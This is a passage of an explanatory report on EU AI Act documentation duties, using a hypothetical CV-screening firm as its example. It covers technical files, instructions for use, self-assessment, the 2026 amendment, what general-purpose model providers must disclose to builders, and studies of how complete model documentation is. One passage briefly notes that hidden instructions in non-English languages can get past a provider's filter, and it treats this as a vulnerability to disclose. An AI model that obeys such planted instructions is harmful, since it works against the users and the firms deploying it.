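Annex IV lists topics but doesn't give a layout. *TechOps* (Lucaj, Loosley and colleagues, 2025) provides one as three open-source templates, for datasets, models and applications. Each team documents its own part and refers to the others' documents, so nobody has to copy information that may later change. The data team records where the data came from and how it labelled them. The model team records training settings and test results. The application team records intended use, limits and how people operate the product.

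The team developed the templates with feedback from engineers, lawyers, managers and product specialists at several companies. It then tried each template on a real case. It used the model template to document a neural network that picks out human silhouettes in photographs, and the data template to document a set of skin tones for fairness tests. It used the application template to document a safety system for construction sites that analyses live video and sensor data.

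The work showed that filling in a legal template is largely a problem of translating the Act's abstract requirements into the specific measurements and decisions engineers need to write down. Teams also used different words, tools and data formats for similar things. Documents detailed enough to prove compliance were hard for non-specialists to read, so Lucaj and colleagues recommend short summaries that expand into the full detail. They also advise leaving each version of a document unchanged and starting a new one when the system changes. This is probably their most useful advice for a file that has to last ten years, because an authority will want to know what the firm knew on the day it sold the tool.

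They conclude that the templates can be a practical tool for regulatory compliance. That is plausible, but the construction system appears to have no connection with the other two cases, so the trials are weak evidence of how well the three templates work together on one product. The team also couldn't test the templates against an authority's judgement, because the duty to write the file doesn't apply yet. The screening firm would also find the model template hard to use, because its model provider has most of the answers.

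### What the employer receives

The European Commission's *Article 13* requires instructions for use that are "concise, complete, correct and clear". They must cover six items, again with invented entries here:

| Item | Useful to the retail chain | Not useful |
|---|---|---|
| Who the provider is | Company name, and a support address that staff monitor | A form for sales enquiries |
| What the tool can and can't do | For shop and warehouse jobs only. Shortlists 80% of suitable applicants, but 71% of those with a career break. Scores within five points of each other mean the same. | "Highly accurate for every role" |
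| Planned changes | Up to four model updates a year, each after the same tests | "Features may change" |
| Human oversight | Read every CV in the ten places below the cut-off, and allow three minutes for each | "Always apply human judgement" |
| Resources and upkeep | Support until December 2030; check the job description before each new vacancy | "Needs an internet connection" |
| Logs | How to save each ranking with its date and version number | "Logs available on request" |

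It is hard to make instructions for use both concise and complete, because their readers need different things. A recruiter needs perhaps one page, while the manager who buys the tool needs the test results and the HR system's administrator needs the part about logs. The firm could write a page for each of them and put the remaining material after those pages.

Deployers of high-risk systems have to follow the instructions, so what the firm writes about oversight also divides the blame between the firm and the deployer. If the instructions require a recruiter to read every CV in full, 300 CVs at three minutes each will take 15 hours. If the firm knows that its customers buy the tool because their recruiters have an hour, it is describing a safeguard that won't exist, and the chain will be in breach from the first day. The instructions could instead require a recruiter to read ten CVs below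 the cut-off. That takes half an hour, and a recruiter might really do it.

Annex IV lists accuracy for specific groups among the contents of the technical file, but Article 13 requires it in the instructions only "when appropriate". An authority could therefore know that the tool is less accurate for people with career breaks while the chain using it does not. It's hard to think of a hiring tool for which group results would be inappropriate, and a buyer should insist on them. The instructions are part of the technical file, so an official who has the file can compare the claims made to customers with the test reports.

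### Conformity assessment by internal control

Annex III of the Act lists eight areas of high-risk use, including education, employment, credit and law enforcement. According to the online copy of the Act on Springlex, developers in every area except biometrics carry out the conformity assessment themselves, without a "notified body" (an outside organisation that a member state has designated to assess products).

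*Annex VI Conformity assessment procedure based on internal control* takes up less than a page. The firm:

1. verifies that its quality management system meets the Act's requirements;
2. examines its own technical file to judge whether the tool complies;
3. verifies that the way it developed the tool, and its plan for monitoring it, match the file.

The firm then signs the declaration of conformity and puts the CE mark on the product. None of the three steps requires a new test. If the firm never tested the system on Polish CVs, an examiner reading the file will notice only if they already think Polish CVs matter. The examiner should therefore be someone who didn't write the file, although Annex VI doesn't require this.

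The rules for biometric systems, such as face recognition, are stricter. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 43*, the developer must use a notified body unless it has fully applied the relevant harmonised standards. Those standards are still being developed, so a developer assessing a biometric system today would need this outside assessment. Once the standards exist, a developer who follows them in full can choose internal control instead. Under the European Commission's *Annex VII*, the notified body examines both the quality management system and the technical file, then keeps the management system under surveillance.

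AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices, goes through the assessment required by the product's own law, with the AI requirements added. This assessment often involves a notified body, but some product laws let manufacturers go without one if they have followed harmonised standards. The European Union kept this option in 2026, provided the manufacturer has also applied standards or common specifications covering all the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Machinery now follows a separate route, in which the Commission will write equivalent AI requirements into the machinery regulation.

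### Should developers assess themselves?

The official argument for self-assessment is that professional certifiers have experience in product safety, while the risks here are of a different kind. The European Commission's *Recital 125* therefore limits outside assessment, at least in the first phase. There are also few assessors. The Commission's 2025 proposal to amend the Act lists delays in designating conformity assessment bodies among the problems with implementing it. If every hiring tool needed assessment by a notified body, small firms would probably wait longest. The firm would also pay the outside body, which would spend much of its time reading the firm's own file.

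Cost is the other argument. The Commission's 2021 impact assessment estimated that meeting the requirements would cost about €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system worth around €170,000, and that verification could add €3,000 to €7,500. Together that is between 5% and 9% of the system's value. The estimate looks low to me for a file like the one in the table. At €60 an hour, €7,000 pays for about 117 hours, and the firm has to build test sets, run them for each group, write up the risks and repeat much of this after every change. If the real cost is several times higher, there is a stronger case for sparing small firms an outside assessor's fee, but those firms will also be more tempted to write a thin file.

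One argument against self-assessment is that nobody outside the firm has to read the file before the tool starts rejecting people. The firm sets its own limits for acceptable risk, writes up how it met them and then judges what it wrote. It can miss a fault this way even if it is honest, and if it is careless, it has little to fear unless an authority asks questions.

A provider that breaches its duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, and for small firms the lower figure is the maximum. A small firm with a turnover of €4 million therefore risks a fine of at most €120,000. If there is a 1% chance each year that an authority asks for the technical file, finds it inadequate and imposes the full fine, the expected cost is €1,200 a year. At 10% it would be €12,000. An authority can also take a product off the market, which may worry the firm more, but that risk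 also depends on whether anyone checks.

Self-declaration has a decent record for many ordinary products, which is a reasonable point in its favor, but complaints will expose fewer faults in hiring tools than in products such as toasters. The owner of a toaster that catches fire knows that something is wrong. An applicant whom a screening tool wrongly rejects gets the same email as every other rejected applicant, and the employer never meets the person it should have hired. I think internal control is defensible for hiring tools while assessors are scarce, provided that authorities request a random sample of files each year instead of waiting for complaints. Otherwise, the technical file could easily become a document that only its author reads.

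### The delay and the 2026 amendment

The high-risk duties were due to apply to Annex III uses, including hiring, from 2 August 2026. They now apply from **2 December 2027**. For AI in regulated products, the date moved by a year to **2 August 2028**. The amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, is dated 8 July 2026 and has been in force since 27 July. A timeline from the European Parliament's research service dates the adoption to 29 May, but the regulation itself records Parliament's position on 16 June and the Council's decision on 29 June.

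The amendment lets "small mid-caps" (under 750 staff) write the technical file in a simplified way, as small and medium-sized enterprises (under 250) already could. A simplified file must still cover all nine points, and it must use a form that the Commission has to draw up and notified bodies have to accept. Simplified quality management, previously open only to the very smallest firms, is now open to any small or medium-sized enterprise without partner or linked companies, but only for certain elements, which the Commission will set out in guidelines. Small mid-caps also get the lower cap on fines.

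Supporters of the delay argue mainly that it avoids legal uncertainty, and the European Parliament gave the same reason after voting for the changes by 423 to 57, with 174 abstentions. They have a point, because the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and many countries were late in setting up their authorities. A firm required to comply in August 2026 would have had to guess what an authority would accept, and might have had no authority to ask.

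Raposo (2026), who finds the Act too burdensome, criticises the amendment in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*. She calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and thinks they only give the EU more time. She is largely right about the technical file, since the amendment leaves the nine points of Annex IV unchanged. The extra time may also be too short. The new dates apply whether or not the standards are ready, and the Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish its template for the monitoring plan, three months before hiring tools need a plan.

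I think a different objection is more serious, because it concerns the applicants. The Act exempts high-risk systems that were on the market before the duties apply, unless their design changes significantly. The European Union has clarified that one unit is enough, so if the screening firm lawfully sells its tool to a single employer by 1 December 2027, it can keep selling the same design to others without a technical file. Only systems meant for public authorities have a final deadline, 2 August 2030. The delay therefore means that another sixteen months' worth of products may never need a file.

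The exemption may not last for a tool built on another company's model, because the provider will eventually withdraw the model, and replacing it could well be a significant change. Until then, the firm has a reason to avoid improvements that would end the exemption, possibly including a fix to how the tool treats career breaks. A retail chain that buys a screening tool in 2028 should ask when the firm first sold that version and whether a technical file exists.

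## What general-purpose model providers must tell the firms that build on them

Some entries in the screening firm's technical file concern a model that another company trained. EU law gives the firm two ways to get the information it needs for them. Article 53 of the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to supply documentation to companies that build on those models. Article 25(4) requires the developer of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on any further help the developer needs.

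### What Article 53 requires

Under the European Commission's *Article 53*, which gives the text as of July 2026, a model provider prepares one set of documents for authorities and another for firms that build on the model. Authorities can request the first set, which covers how the provider trained and tested the model and the results of its evaluation. The provider must give builders the second set, which must provide "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model and enable them to meet their own duties under the EU AI Act. This set must also contain at least the items in Annex XII.

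The duty in Article 53 covers any firm that intends to build a system on the model, so a firm can ask for information before it buys anything, which is probably when the provider is keenest to answer. The article also does not mention a contract between the provider and the firm, which helps firms that rent the model through a cloud company.

The list in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex XII* is mostly about connecting the model to other software. It includes:

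- the tasks the model is for and the kinds of system it suits;
- the acceptable use policy and the licence;
- the release date and methods of distribution;
- the architecture and number of parameters;
- the format and maximum size of inputs and outputs;
- the tools and infrastructure a builder needs;
- the type and origin of the data, and how the provider curated them.

Nothing on Annex XII's list concerns accuracy, failures or bias. A provider could supply every item without giving the firm the understanding of the model's limitations that Article 53 requires. The list is only a minimum, so the broader requirement still applies, but it is much easier to prove that a provider left out the licence than that it left a customer with a poor understanding of the model.

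### Open-source models

Article 53 exempts providers of some open-source models from producing either set of documents. The licence must let people access, use, modify and distribute the model, and the provider must publish its weights and information on its architecture and use. A downloadable model whose licence forbids commercial use would probably not qualify. The exemption doesn't cover models with systemic risk, which are broadly the most capable ones. Exempt providers must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

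The exemption for open models makes some sense, because anybody can examine them. But a small firm can't tell from a model's weights how well it reads Polish CVs. The firm has to run the same tests as one that rents a closed model, although it can also run some that an API doesn't allow.

A provider that is exempt from documenting its model can still be required to have a written agreement under Article 25(4), because that provision's open-source exemption does not cover general-purpose models.

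### When fine-tuning makes a firm the provider

The Act doesn't explicitly define when someone who fine-tunes a model becomes its provider. Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on GPAI providers* (2024) says that anyone who fine-tunes an existing model to create a new one is likely to count as its provider. The Commission's later guidance set a much higher threshold, a third of the computing power used to train the original model, which the screening firm is unlikely to approach.

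A company that does reach the threshold has to document only what it changed, according to the Code of Practice chapter reproduced in AGORA's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* (2025). The company names the original model and describes its own training and data. Anyone building on the modified model also needs the original provider's documentation.

The high threshold leaves a gap. Suppose a small company fine-tunes a model on CVs and sells the new version to screening firms. The fine-tuning uses well under a third of the compute used to train the original model, so the company doesn't have to document its changes under Article 53. Yet those changes may matter more to its customers than anything the original provider did. The customers would have to rely on Article 25(4), which has expressly covered suppliers of AI models since July 2026.

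### The Model Documentation Form

The Code of Practice contains a form that providers can use to show that they comply with Article 53. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) lists 21 companies that have signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it must show in another way that it meets the documentation duties. Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek are not on the list, but Article 53 applies to providers whether or not they sign.

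Each entry in the European Commission's *Model Documentation Form* has tick boxes showing who should receive it. Providers should give firms that build on their models the entries marked for them without waiting for a request, while authorities have to request theirs.

| Information | Builders | National authorities | AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name, versions, release dates, architecture, and any model it is based on | Yes | Yes | Yes |
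| Uses, kinds of system, and acceptable use policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Types of input and output | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Maximum size of inputs and outputs | Yes | No | Yes |
| How to integrate the model, and the hardware and software it needs | Yes | No | No |
| Number of parameters | Range | Range | Closer figure |
| Types of data, their broad origin, and how the provider cleaned them | Yes | Yes | Yes |
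| How the provider obtained and selected the data | No | Yes | Yes |
| Languages, regions and subjects the data cover | No | Yes | Yes |
| Measures against unsuitable data and against bias | No | Yes | Yes |
| Main training steps, and the reasons for design choices | No | Yes | Yes |
| Amount of data, training time and computing power | No | Rough figures | Closer figures |
| Energy used in training | No | Yes | Yes |
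| Test results | No entry | No entry | No entry |
| Known limitations | No entry | No entry | No entry |

The builders' column is useful for writing software. For example, if a firm wants to score 300 CVs of 1,000 tokens each, and the form gives a maximum input of 200,000 tokens, the firm knows it has to split the 300,000-token batch and check whether scores from the two halves are comparable.

The column is much less useful for judging the model. A provider can fill in "intended uses" by listing either the uses it intends or the ones it restricts. If it writes only "no surveillance", the entry is complete, but the firm still doesn't know whether the provider designed the model for long, badly formatted documents. The descriptions builders receive are also short. Their recommended lengths total 1,120 words, compared with 1,900 for those that only authorities receive. Builders get a range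 for the number of parameters, even though Annex XII lists the number itself.

National authorities get the information in their column through the AI Office, and only when they strictly need it, for instance to assess a high-risk system built on another company's model. An official examining the screening firm's tool could therefore find out which languages the training data covered and whether the provider did anything about bias, while the firm, which has to defend the tool, might know neither.

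The official form has no field for known limitations, as the bottom of the table shows, although *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) says the form encourages providers to record them. The form's closest entry is for the kinds of system the model shouldn't go into, which doesn't cover a flaw such as misreading two-column CVs. For models with systemic risk, the Code's safety chapter covers evaluations, but the chapter's Model Report goes to the AI Office.

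A provider could complete every field of the form without reporting any test results, although signatories can publish them in a model card, and the largest ones do. The Code also states that following it isn't conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act.

### Asking for more

The Code's main remedy is Measure 1.2, which requires signatories to publish contact details that builders can use to request additional information. Signatories must answer a request if the builder needs the information to understand the model's capabilities and limitations or to comply with the Act. They must answer within a reasonable time, and within 14 days at the latest except in exceptional circumstances.

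Such a request is better when it is narrow, because a broad one like "Please send your bias tests" is easy to refuse. The firm could instead write, "We have to state our tool's accuracy. Have you measured how well version 4.2 extracts dates from Polish documents? If so, what was the result, and on how many documents?" Even the answer "We haven't tested this" is useful, because the firm then knows it has to run the test itself.

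Fourteen days is a reasonable wait for the answer to one question, but it is slow during an update. Suppose the provider gives 30 days' notice of a new version. The firm asks about it on day 1, gets an answer on day 15 and immediately asks a follow-up question. The second answer may not arrive until day 29, which leaves one day for testing. The firm needs longer notice or faster answers, which it can get only by contract.

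The written agreement under Article 25(4) should help here. Schnurr suggests what suppliers might share to support several of the developer's duties. For accuracy and security, his list includes average performance, how much it varies between settings, what might make it deteriorate, and known vulnerabilities. For serious incidents, it includes those in other companies' products that use the same model. The developer has no other reliable way to learn, for example, that a rival's tool built on the same model has started rejecting everyone with a foreign degree.

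Schnurr also reads Article 25(4) as covering only requests tied to a specific legal duty. Otherwise, he thinks, suppliers could get so many speculative requests that legitimate ones would be delayed. He proposes that the more a component affects a system's risks, the more the developer should be able to ask about it. By that measure, the screening firm can ask a lot, since the model does the ranking.

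Under his recommendations, a supplier could also rule out high-risk uses in its terms, unless it knew of and accepted such a use, for instance by marketing its product for that use. That is fair to a company that really doesn't want its model used in hiring. But if most large providers adopted such terms, screening firms would have to find another model, quite possibly an open one with less documentation.

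The 2026 amendment strengthened Article 25 unevenly. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) lists the new cooperation duties among the provisions that first appeared in the final negotiations. The amended text published by the European Commission expressly requires a vendor to disclose "known limitations and failure modes" if another company has taken over its legal position, but does not expressly require this of a company that supplies a model to the developer of a high-risk system. The screening firm has a good argument that it needs the same information, but it has to negotiate for it.

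A firm that builds on a general-purpose model is in a weak negotiating position because, as Punzi and colleagues point out, the model provider has most of the expertise, testing resources and bargaining power. The AI Office may publish voluntary contract terms, but had not done so when Punzi and colleagues wrote in November 2026. In the meantime, they point to model clauses for public procurement and to samples from the Society for Computers and Law. The European Commission has planned guidelines on responsibilities along the value chain.

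Article 25 itself sets no penalty for a supplier that refuses to agree. In April 2026, MLex's *EU lawmakers set to agree on tighter value chain duties* reported that parliamentary officials had provisionally agreed to allow penalties for breaches. Either way, the high-risk duties that the supplier agreement supports don't apply to hiring tools until December 2027, so for now the firm is better off relying on Article 53.

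### Reasons for withholding information

Providers have legitimate reasons not to disclose everything. A rival could use details of how a company selected its data or trained its model. Schnurr adds that providers may consider performance figures sensitive, and that attackers could exploit information about vulnerabilities. If providers find disclosure duties too broad or too uncertain, they may stop offering their models for high-risk uses, including valuable ones such as medicine.

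Article 53 protects trade secrets and confidential business information. Article 25 is less clear, because its clause on trade secrets names paragraphs 2 and 3 but not paragraph 4, which covers the written agreements. A builder could therefore argue that suppliers can't cite trade secrets to withhold information under paragraph 4. That argument would probably fail, because Recital 88 of the Act says that information sharing shouldn't compromise suppliers' trade secrets.

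The trade-secret argument is strong for training methods but much weaker for test results. Any customer can send 300 Polish CVs to the model and count the mistakes, so the error rate isn't much of a secret. The provider could reply that the firm should run the test itself, and Schnurr's minimum standard partly supports this, because it covers only what the firm can't reasonably find out alone. But if 500 firms each run the same €4,000 test, they spend €2 million to learn what the provider could have told them all for €4,000.

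A provider could report, for example, that 2% of hidden instructions still work, mostly those in languages other than English, without listing the exact phrases that get past its filter. That is enough information for a firm to restrict its tool's permissions, and it helps attackers less than the list would.

Schnurr proposes different channels for information of different sensitivity. Providers could publish general facts, share performance figures under a confidentiality agreement, and show the most sensitive material only to an authority or a trusted third party. This seems the best answer to both concerns, but it gives the builder less information to work with. If an outside expert confirms that the provider "adequately addressed bias", the screening firm can record that in its file but can't work out which applicants to test. Schnurr also concedes that Article 25(4) alone doesn't currently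 provide for disclosure to an authority or a third party. The parties could arrange for a third party by contract, but letting a supplier report to an authority instead of the developer would change who it owes the duty to.

### What the screening firm still has to test

Punzi and colleagues worked with developers and compliance staff at a bank on a case much like the screening tool. Their hypothetical system uses another company's model, without fine-tuning, to read CVs and job descriptions, score applicants and produce a shortlist. They turned the Act's requirements for such a system into a checklist of 94 items with 488 questions, including which features of a CV the developer assumes will predict job performance, and whether the developer can see the whole computation, including the parts that other companies' software performs.

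They conclude that the Act and the Code leave significant gaps in the information that builders receive. The table shows these gaps for the screening firm, assuming that its provider has completed the form and nothing more.

| The firm's duty | What it needs from the provider | What the form gives it | What it has to test or record itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manage risks | Known risks, safeguards, and what the provider tested | Intended or restricted uses | Whether career breaks, names or addresses change a ranking |
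| Use suitable data | Languages covered, gaps, and checks for bias | Types of data, broad origin, and cleaning methods | Results on CVs like those its customers receive |
| Keep logs | Which logs the provider keeps, and how to get them | Nothing | Every input, output and model version |
| Inform employers | Conditions in which the model does badly | Input formats and maximum size | Accuracy for each language, layout and group |
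| Enable human oversight | Whether the model's stated reasons are reliable | Nothing | Whether changing the stated reason changes the score |
| Ensure accuracy and security | Error rates, vulnerabilities and fixes | Software and hardware requirements | Misread CVs, hidden instructions and API failures |
| Monitor the tool and report incidents | Notice of changes, and incidents in other products | An updated form | Complaints, and the main tests again after each change |

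The checklist is long, but the firm can do much of this work alone. Punzi and colleagues work through seven sample questions about scoring and list the provider's model card as possible evidence for only two of them, alongside evidence the firm can produce itself. For most of the others, they suggest evidence that the firm can produce without the provider's help, such as prompt templates, logs, alerts, and tests that remove one feature of a CV to see how the score changes.

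A firm can't easily learn from such tests why the model behaves as it does. If the tool marks down applicants from one region, the cause might be the firm's prompt or something in the training data. The firm can rewrite the prompt and test again. If that doesn't work, it needs the provider's help, because it can't examine or change the model. With an open model, it could also analyse which features drive the scores, although that takes expertise a small firm may not have.

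The oversight row deserves attention because recruiters are likely to believe the reason the tool gives for each ranking. Suppose it gives "little retail experience" as the reason for 100 low scores. The firm adds two years of shop work to each of those CVs and runs them again. If only 40 scores rise noticeably, the stated reason was probably wrong or incomplete for the other 60. Under Article 86 of the Act, applicants can ask the employer to explain the main elements of a decision. If the retail chain passes on the tool's reason, it may unknowingly give them a false explanation.

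The checklist has limits as evidence because the team developed it with one bank, without job applicants or civil-society groups, and has not yet studied whether it helps real developers. Answering all 488 questions would also take about 81 hours at ten minutes each, not including any testing. A small firm might sensibly start with the questions about scoring, where a mistake does the most harm.

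If the tool becomes an agent that uses several models, the firm might receive a completed form for each. None would cover errors that pass from one model to the next, so the firm would have to test the models together.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties under Article 53 have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information, evaluate models, restrict their availability and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). It can fine a provider solely for refusing a request for information. Models that were on the market before August 2025 still have a transition period (Wilson Sonsini, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026), so a firm using an older model should check whether that period covers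 it.

Builders have their own complaints channel under Article 89(2), which the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) describes. The screening firm fills in a form in any official EU language, shows that it builds on the model, and explains how the provider has breached Articles 53 to 55. It should attach evidence where it can. A dated, unanswered request would be good evidence, so the firm should send the provider its questions in writing, even if it has a friendly contact there.

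The channel doesn't cover Article 25(4), so a firm whose provider won't sign a written agreement has to present its complaint as one about Article 53. It also isn't anonymous. The Commission promises confidentiality, but a provider that has just refused one customer's unusual question about Polish CVs could guess who complained. A small firm that depends on one provider may prefer to switch models or say nothing.

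Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. He reads the requests as a sign that the Office expects providers to have their documentation ready. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that the Commission had asked leading developers about cybersecurity, safety and copyright.

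On 1 September the Commission said it had sent requests to more than 30 companies, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026). It didn't name them, and such requests come before any decision to open a formal investigation. The figure may overstate how many companies had to answer questions about safety, because Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act enforcement starts with AI lab security requests* describes these requests as a separate set about copyright.

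The Commission then sharpened its language. When asked on 11 September about the incidents with OpenAI's agents, its spokesman Thomas Regnier said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

In the next reported step, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents they had had, where these affected the EU and what the companies had changed since (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The newsletter, dated 24 November, mentions no fine or formal proceeding. It reports an open letter in which civil-society groups, researchers and two members of the European Parliament call for full enforcement. They also want the EU to be able to verify what providers claim, because the most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations.

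The AI Office understandably began with security incidents, which were urgent and affected more people than an incomplete form. But the reported questions give builders little guidance on what providers must tell them. Until the Office decides a complaint or publishes its contract terms, a provider and a screening firm can reasonably disagree about how much information gives the firm "a good understanding" of a model's limitations.

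## How complete and current published documentation is

The screening firm will rely heavily on documents the model provider has already published, whatever the law entitles it to. These documents should be complete, accurate and current, but one can have some of these qualities without the others. For example, a model card might truthfully report that version 4.1 extracts 96% of job dates correctly, and cover everything else the firm wants to know. If the firm's tool runs on version 4.2, the card is complete and accurate but out of date.

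Whether documentation exists is easier to measure than whether it is complete, accurate or current, because a program can check millions of web pages for a file. Measuring completeness requires a list of what a document should contain, and researchers don't all use the same one. Checking accuracy requires repeating the developer's tests, and checking whether a document is current requires knowing which version customers are getting. Most of the research covers only existence and completeness.

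### What the largest developers disclose

The best-known measure of completeness is the Foundation Model Transparency Index ("foundation model" means roughly the same as general-purpose model). The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 indicators worth one point each. Of these, 34 cover what goes into a model, 30 cover the model and its release, and 36 cover its use afterwards. Two researchers scored each company separately, and the companies could then contest their scores. The researchers judged whether a company had disclosed enough, so a company that published a wrong figure could still get the point.

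The average score was just under 41. IBM scored 95, Writer 72 and AI21 Labs 66. Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba scored from 46 down to 26, in that order. Mistral scored 18, and Midjourney and xAI each scored 14.

| Area | Average score | What companies disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Properties of the training data | 15% | Eight companies gave nothing on size, languages or subjects |
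| Amount and kinds of use | 25% | No company gave detailed figures on how much people use its main model |
| Computing power and energy | 26% | Only IBM and Writer gave the computing power used in the final training run |
| Risks | 32% | Four companies tested for risks before release and published the results at release |
| Safeguards in the model | 37% | Three companies published tests of how well these work |
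| Capabilities | 40% | Twelve companies published test results, but none disclosed how far the test questions overlapped with the training data |
| Acceptable use policy | 69% | Every company listed permitted and prohibited uses |
| Safeguards for builders and users | 75% | Most companies gave advice on responsible use |

The overlap matters because a model can score well on questions that were in its training data. The screening firm can manage without knowing how much electricity the training used, but knowing the mix of languages in the data would help it decide whether to test Polish CVs first.

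Companies that let anyone download their main model averaged 50 points, and the others averaged 35. But within the first group, IBM and AI21 Labs averaged 81, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 30, less than the closed developers. A firm can't learn what data a model was trained on just by downloading it.

The Index counts only public information. A provider could give builders everything that Article 53 of the AI Act requires and still score badly, because it can share that information privately. Mistral signed the whole EU Code of Practice but scored 18 on the Index.

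### How much transparency has declined

The 2025 average was 17 points lower than the 2024 average of 58, with much of the drop due to changes in the Index. Only nine of the 100 indicators stayed the same, 55 were new, and Wan and colleagues deliberately made some of the others stricter. For example, a company could get a point in 2024 for a vague description of what its model could do, but in 2025 it had to list the capabilities it had specifically trained for.

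The group of companies also changed, and the four that joined in 2025 (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) averaged 21.5. The average for the nine companies in both editions fell from roughly 55 to 49. Seven of the nine scored lower, while IBM and Writer improved considerably.

The Index team also collected the information differently. In 2024 every company wrote its own report and could reveal new facts in it. According to the project's own summary, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), only 30% of the companies contacted agreed to write a report in 2025, down from 74%. The team wrote the reports for the other six companies from public sources. Those six averaged 25 points, compared with 54 for companies that wrote their own. The gap probably reflects both how open the companies are and how much easier it is for a company to find its own information.

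Disclosure did decline in some cases. In 2024 AI21 Labs disclosed that it had trained its model on 1.2 trillion tokens, and OpenAI named its supplier of computing power. Neither gave the equivalent information for its 2025 model. Examples like these are better evidence than the two averages because they compare the same company on the same question.

The 2025 edition appears to be the latest. It covers the companies' main models as of May 2025, such as Claude 4 and OpenAI's o3, which newer models have since replaced. It also came too early to show much effect from the EU's duties for model providers, which began that August. Wan and colleagues expect the next edition to show more openness about training data, because the AI Act requires providers to publish a summary of it.

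*AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) rated xAI's public documentation about 80% complete, whereas the Index gave the company 14 out of 100. For the *Atlas*, three language models searched for public documentation of 50 models and voted on how complete it was. The two projects may not have scored the same xAI models, and scoring by language models may be less reliable, but the projects also used different checklists. The *Atlas* gives 45% of the marks for safety tests and critical risks, and only 20% for training data, hardware, software and energy combined, so a company could score 80% without disclosing anything about those four subjects. Before using any completeness score, a buyer should check whether the checklist covers the information they need.

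### Model cards on Hugging Face

The Index covers only a few large companies. Most models come from smaller developers, many of whom publish them on Hugging Face. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024), the classic study of their documentation, examined the platform as it stood in October 2022. Only 32,111 of its 74,970 model repositories had a model card, but those accounted for 90.5% of downloads. The team used keywords to detect which sections of the cards developers had filled in.

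| Section | All cards | 100 most downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Even among the most popular models, more than half of the cards had no section on limitations. The keyword method doesn't measure the quality of a section, so a developer who wrote only "This model may have limitations" could have counted as having filled it in.

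More models now have cards. *Studying AI Act Mentions* (Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold, 2026) found cards for 66.4% of about three million models in public repositories created up to 2 September 2026. That figure shows only how many models have a card, since an empty template counts as one. Software may also have written some of the text. In Liang and colleagues' data, automated model-building tools appear to have produced about 85% of the sections on environmental impact.

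Mojica-Hanke and colleagues mainly studied how developers respond to the EU AI Act. They searched more than 4.2 million cards for models, datasets and applications, and two people classified the matches by hand. Only 1,394 cards mentioned the Act, or about one in 3,000. Of the 1,012 model cards among them, 94% mentioned it in a statement about compliance or responsibility, often just a sentence or a paragraph. Some developers declared that they complied, and others told users in the EU that the Act applied to their use of the model, but few explained how they had met a requirement.

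In one card, the developer claimed that its model wasn't a general-purpose model because training had used too little computing power. The developer attributed the threshold to the Act, but it comes from Commission guidelines that aren't legally binding.

The low number of mentions is weak evidence of how many developers comply. A card can contain the required information without naming the Act, many small models aren't general-purpose, and open-source developers are exempt from some of the duties. The study also left out cards in other languages. The study is better evidence about the mentions themselves, most of which would not help a firm fill in a technical file.

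### AI bills of materials

An AI bill of materials is an inventory that software can read. The two main formats, SPDX and CycloneDX, began as ways to list the components of ordinary software and now also have fields for models and datasets. A CycloneDX record for a model starts with the format version and a serial number. It then gives the model's name, version and licence, and can include a description, the training datasets, known limitations and links to code or papers.

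These records are most useful when something goes wrong with a component. Suppose a company has 40 AI products and learns that one dataset contains stolen medical records. Good bills of materials would let it find every affected product in one search instead of asking 40 teams.

In July 2026 a study measured how much these records would contain if developers generated them from what is on Hugging Face. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, took 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads each and ran a tool from OWASP, a software security organisation, on all of them. The tool scores each record out of 100. In each category, it multiplies the share of fields present by the points available:

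Score = sum of (fields present ÷ total fields × points available) × penalty for missing important fields

| Category | Points available | Average share | Average points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required format fields | 20 | 100% | 20.0 |
| Metadata, such as purpose and supplier | 20 | 40% | 8.0 |
| Name, version, licence and description | 20 | 82% | 16.4 |
| Model-card information | 30 | 20% | 5.9 |
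| Links to other sources | 10 | 68% | 6.8 |

These add up to about 57 points, and penalties bring the average down to 54. Nearly two thirds of the 57 come from the required fields and basic facts such as the model's name. Even the lowest score among the 97,940 records was 46.6, so a score near 50 doesn't show that half of the useful information is there.

A record can pass validation with very little information in it, because validation checks its structure. Almost every record had something in the description field, but only 211 (0.22%) had a meaningful description. Text such as "No description available" also counts as filling the field. The records listed datasets for 39% of models, technical limitations for 17% and a safety assessment for 10%.

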